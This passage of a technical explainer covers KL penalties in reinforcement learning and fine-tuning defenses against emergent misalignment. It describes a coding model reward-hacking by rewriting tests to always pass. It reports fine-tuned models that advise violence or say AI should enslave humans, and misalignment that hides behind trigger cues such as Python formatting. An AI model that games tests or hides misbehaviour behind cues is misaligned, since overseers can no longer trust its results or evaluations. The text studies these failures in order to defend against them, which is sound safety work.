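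They tested the method on dialogue and programming tasks, with a learning rate high enough that training with a default KL penalty began to collapse. Tuning the penalty made training stable, but the reward leveled off early. With no constraint, training eventually collapsed. With the editor, the reward kept rising while the model moved steadily away from the original.

On four programming benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.2 percent before training, 29.3 percent after training with DAPO, and 33.0 percent with the editor added. Adding the editor made training take 48 percent longer.

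The editor cannot protect against a faulty reward, because the model learns only from corrections that raise that same reward. Suppose a programming model cheats by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. If the editor replaces the cheat with an honest but imperfect solution, the score falls and the method discards the correction.

Huang and colleagues add one correct solution from the best earlier checkpoint to each group of answers, so training keeps reinforcing methods that the model might otherwise lose. This stabilized training where an ordinary KL penalty had failed. The anchor here supplies good solutions without directly penalizing new ones.

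### Penalties that do not do what their formula says

Comparing these results is difficult because two papers can report the same β and apply different penalties. Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence over all possible texts, so developers estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimates for each token:

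K1 = ln( new/ref )

K3 = ref/new − 1 − ln( ref/new )

Both give the right divergence on average. But training also requires an estimate of how the divergence changes as the model changes, and that estimate depends on whether developers subtract the divergence estimate from the reward or add it to the *loss*, the quantity that training directly minimizes. The table shows what happened when the samples came from the current model.

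| Estimate and position | Average effect on the model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss adds random noise but has no effect on average, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1 and the pressures on different tokens cancel out. A paper that tested this version and found no benefit would not have tested a KL penalty.

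GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, and both Liu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues give this formula. Shah and colleagues show that, on average, it reduces KL(ref ‖ new) at each token, whereas the standard penalty reduces KL(new ‖ ref). This version penalizes the model for dropping things the reference does. The closed-form solution and the β/k rule therefore do not strictly apply to such runs, although a reset would still loosen the limit.

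For one 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0.05, K1 in the reward also outperformed K3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions. Large systems often save time by training on samples from older versions of the model. In that setting, both stable versions of the penalty prevented instability that occurred without a penalty.

The bias also complicates Huang and colleagues' explanation of why the penalty failed, since their main experiments used K3. But they saw the same pattern with an estimate that avoids this bias, so the failure doesn't seem to depend on using K3.

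### What the limit protects after it moves

A KL limit with a fixed reference applies to the total distance from one known model, but with resets it applies only to the distance covered since the last reset. In the ten-round example, no round moves the policy more than about 0.13 nats from its current reference, but the final policy is 4.6 nats from the original. Someone who monitored only the divergence from the current reference would miss this larger change. Keeping a copy of the original model is enough to measure it as well.

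Guarantees weaken in the same way as updates accumulate. Suppose each of eight updates came with 95 percent confidence that it would lower performance by no more than one percentage point. Across all eight, we could only be at least 60 percent confident that the total loss was no more than eight points. A KL penalty with resets doesn't provide even this guarantee, because a small divergence can still include a harmful change.

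A reset can also make the penalty protect a new fault. Suppose a model learns to cheat on 99 percent of programming problems before a reset, and the developers then repair the grader so that only honest solutions earn a reward of 1. With β at 1, the next complete round would raise honest solutions from 1 percent to just 2.7 percent, because the penalty now pulls the model toward cheating instead of back toward the honesty of the original reference.

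The moving anchor still slows change within each round, which gives developers time to test the model before making it the new reference. If they reset only after it passes, the penalty keeps the next model near one that passed. Resetting this way protects only what the tests measure. Huang and colleagues chose their reference by its score on competition problems, and a model could do well on those while becoming more willing to help with a cyberattack. Pan and colleagues evaluated resets on mathematics, and Liu and colleagues added programming, science, puzzles and instruction-following. These scores do not show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests after several resets.

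Developers can use different references for different prompts. They could reset the reference for mathematics and keep the original model as a fixed reference for dangerous requests, where better reasoning scores are no reason to change the answer.

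## Fine-tuning an aligned model on narrow data

Companies that sell access to language models often let customers *fine-tune* them, or train them further on the customers' own examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, showed that this training can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. A customer who trains a model to write code may unexpectedly change its answers about cooking or marriage.

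Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, such as advising violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. The newer GPT-4.1, trained the same way, gave harmful answers about 50 percent of the time. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

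The coding examples don't show what to tell a user who is bored or unhappily married, so SPIBB would keep the old answers to such users, which is what the customer wants. But a neural network produces all its answers from the same weights rather than storing each one separately, so training on code can change these answers too.

The examples may also carry some information about the other questions. The same insecure code did not cause similar misalignment when the users in the training data explicitly asked for it, for example to use in a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the code seems to reveal. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' programs probably gives bad advice too, so the model's generalization is a plausible inference about such an assistant, even though nobody wanted the model to behave that way.

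### Adding an anchor to fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defenses that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on four sets of subtly harmful answers covering code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples per run. One defense added a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the KL divergence from the original model, with λ set to 0.1 for the main results.

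The test for emergent misalignment used eight open-ended questions in three formats each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A second test used 30 new questions from the training domain, where a high rate of harmful answers shows that the model learned the behavior in its training examples. A medical school, for example, might want a model that gives flawed advice for students to correct.

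| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The penalty removed at least 90 percent of the emergent misalignment in every case, but it also removed 31 to 62 percent of the behavior the examples were meant to teach. The results were similar on a model with 32 billion parameters.

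Each figure comes from a single run. When Kaczér and colleagues compared penalty strengths, the same setting on legal data gave 2.96 percent instead of 2.21, so small differences mean little. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoffs. They find that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. These problems are unlikely to explain a drop from 25 percent to 2, but they make it hard to rank defenses that all end near 1 or 2 percent.

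The right strength for the penalty depended on the data:

| λ | Code, unrelated questions | Code, training domain | Medical, unrelated questions | Medical, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01% | 51.60% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 52.50% | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 0.54% | 50.23% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 25.69% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.46% | 0.00% | 6.60% |

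A λ of 0.03 prevented most of the emergent misalignment from the code data with almost no downside, but only about half of it from the medical data. A company that doesn't know what its customers will upload would have trouble choosing one λ for everyone.

The measure of distance matters too. Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. This had almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any of the five penalty strengths they tested.

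### Why the penalty also blocks the lesson

Kaczér and colleagues compute the KL divergence on the customer's training examples, since the model is already processing them. On medical data, the penalty therefore discourages changes to the model's answers to medical questions. The penalty does not compare the model's old and new answers to a user who says they are bored. Those answers stay the same only because a model that changes less on medicine tends to change less elsewhere.

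This restriction is almost the reverse of a count-based fallback, because the restriction applies directly where the customer has supplied thousands of examples and only indirectly where there are none.

To measure the downside on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic in which the operators change meaning. In the first altered tier, + means multiply and × means add, so 4 + 2 = 8. They also used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. For GSM8K, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning.

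| Task | Original model | Ordinary training | With KL penalty | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 1 |
| Altered arithmetic, three tiers | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% | 1 |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.60% | 44.55% | 1 |
| GSM8K | 66.33% | 90.66% | 87.66% | Average of 3 |

The anchored model learned nothing about the altered operators, yet it did slightly better in Faroese than the ordinarily trained model. The original model scored at or near zero on both, so a low starting score doesn't explain the difference. The difference probably depends on how firmly the original model rules out the correct answer.

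For each token, training minimizes

−ln new(correct) + λ × KL(new ‖ ref),

if the divergence runs in the usual direction. Suppose the only possible answers to 4 + 2 are 6 and 8, and the original model gives 8 a probability of one in a million. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the new model gives 8 a probability of about 68 percent. If the original model had given 8 a probability of 10 percent, the best value would be 99.96 percent.

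The Faroese task is closer to the second case. Each answer is a phrase from a passage the model has just read, so the model mainly has to learn which words to copy. The original model already solved two thirds of the GSM8K problems. Altered arithmetic, by contrast, requires answers that conflict with what a model learned from ordinary arithmetic.

But the formula predicts only a partial failure. Even if a solution needed three such tokens in a row, the best penalized model would get all three right about 32 percent of the time. Training may have ended far from that best model, but Kaczér and colleagues tested only one penalty strength on this task, so the cause is unclear. They don't establish how often real customers would have the same problem.

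The Faroese and GSM8K differences are small. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the Faroese test five times for some other methods but not for the KL penalty. The three-point gap on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between runs of ordinary training. Raising the penalty's weight to 1 clearly hurt GSM8K accuracy, which fell to 61 percent, below that of the original model.

### Choosing where old behavior should hold

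A more direct approach is to add examples of good behavior on other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary questions and helpful answers into the customer's data, increasing its size by 5 percent. The loss on these added examples rises if the model starts to answer the questions badly, while the customer's own examples carry no penalty.

Choosing the examples at random worked fairly well, but some examples are more useful than others. A recipe for soup may look equally likely to a good model and a malicious one, so training on it does little to keep them apart. Kaczér and colleagues therefore gave each example the score

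(average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε),

where the loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the answer's tokens and ε is a small constant. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned model does. The misaligned models had trained on different subjects from the one under test, as they would if a customer uploaded something new. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

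Using the selected data reduced emergent misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 94 percent, to between 0.3 and 1.5 percent. In the training domain, the model still gave at least 95 percent as many harmful answers as it did without a defense. It learned the altered arithmetic about as well as it did under ordinary training.

The KL penalty still had some advantages. With it, at most 2.3 percent of answers to the unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 11 to 15 percent with the selected data. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty left 2.5 percent misalignment after medical training and 2.9 percent after security training, compared with 7.9 and 5.7 percent with the selected data. Random examples did slightly better than selected ones on that model's legal and security data. Raising the selected data to 50 percent reduced misalignment below half a percent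 on all four datasets, but it also meant training on 50 percent more examples.

Examples can protect old behavior only in situations similar enough to the ones they cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But with an instruction to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25 percent. Reducing the insecure code to 20 percent of the data lowered that rate only to 22 percent.

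In another experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The good examples had apparently taught the model when to behave well. Dubiński and colleagues used ordinary conversations and recipes, so their results don't show whether the selected data would fail in the same way. They also didn't test a KL penalty, which could hide misalignment too. Adding cues from the training data to the standard questions would be a simple way to check either defense.

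### What happens when the penalty stops

If a company applies a KL penalty for only part of the training, the model may not stay in a narrow solution. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found, as Kaczér and colleagues summarize it, that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful in one domain, and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed general harmfulness, but it returned after a little more training without the penalty.

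Changing the learning rate during training doesn't seem to help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning rate schedules when fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They found no run that learned the advice at least as well as another while staying clearly better aligned.

A temporary penalty worked much better against *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers starts to name owls as its favorite animal. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) kept a KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero.

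The fading penalty was tested on five models trained on a teacher model's solutions to math problems. Ordinary training raised the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and the fading penalty cut the increase to 0.9. Math accuracy rose by 22 points with the penalty and 23 without it.

In another test, the teacher solved the problems in French, and the researchers measured how often the student answered English questions in French. The original model scored 29 percent on the math problems, and a language detector classified 5.5 percent of its answers as French. The table shows results for different schedules, with the share of French averaged over training.

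| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Math score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty kept the student answering in English and barely reduced its accuracy, while a late one did badly on both measures. French answers didn't return in large numbers after the penalty ended, unlike the misalignment in Soligo and colleagues' work. This may be because the student could learn the math without adopting French for English questions, so little pressure toward French remained once it had learned the math. When the training answers are themselves harmful, every further example pushes the model toward harm.

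This difference limits what we can conclude about safety from the French result. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment through unrelated data but failed to do it reliably, so they could not test the penalty on misalignment.

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) transmitted misalignment to a student model by training it on number sequences from a misaligned teacher. Their defense estimates how far the student has moved toward the teacher's trait and penalizes only movement beyond a set range. It reduced malicious answers from 29.6 to 6.5 percent with little loss of accuracy on the number task. But developers must know which trait to look for, whereas a general KL penalty also restrains changes they haven't anticipated.

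### Stopping before the damage

Another option is to stop training once the model has learned the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved copies of each every few steps. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one.

Seven runs showed emergent misalignment. For each, the researchers found the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. This copy had already learned at least 90 percent of the task in five of the runs, and 75 and 87 percent in the other two.

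Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model kept getting better at writing insecure code after its misalignment became detectable. Both findings can be true if the model learns most of the skill early and the rest as it becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein's test may also be too lenient, because a slightly misaligned copy could pass as safe if the test couldn't detect the difference.

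Early stopping failed when the harmful training data was more similar to the test questions. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned before they reached 90 percent of the task skill. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that early stopping didn't prevent subliminal learning either. Stopping early helps only if the model learns the wanted behavior before the unwanted one, and a company would have to test for misalignment throughout training to know when to stop.

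### If the original model is at fault

All of these defenses treat the original model's behavior as worth keeping. Kaczér and colleagues say they presume their reference model is aligned, which was reasonable for their test because only 0.08 percent of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned. If a model had a serious fault, the same penalty could preserve that fault, much as preference training can keep a reference model's wrong rankings.

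A KL penalty could also stop a correction from spreading. Suppose a model gives poor advice on both medicine and law, and a company fine-tunes it on thousands of good medical answers. The legal advice might improve too. A penalty toward the faulty model would tend to prevent this, just as it prevents emergent misalignment, because it limits change whether the change is good or bad.

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A simple experiment would take one of Kaczér and colleagues' deliberately misaligned models as the reference, fine-tune it on good answers from one domain with and without the penalty, and compare the two resulting models' answers in other domains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers, and models without safety training became more misaligned than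 models with it. The starting model therefore matters, but the comparison doesn't show what anchoring to a faulty model would do.

Developers may not know that their reference model has a fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The resulting models could look aligned on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained coding cues. If developers used such a model as the reference for later fine-tuning, the penalty would limit how much customers' training changed its behavior on coding prompts, including its misaligned answers.

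Adding good examples gives developers more control, because people or a better model can write the answers. Kaczér and colleagues also tried having the original model write them. This kept the 32-billion-parameter model more coherent after training than outside answers did, but any mistakes in the original model's answers would become part of the training data.
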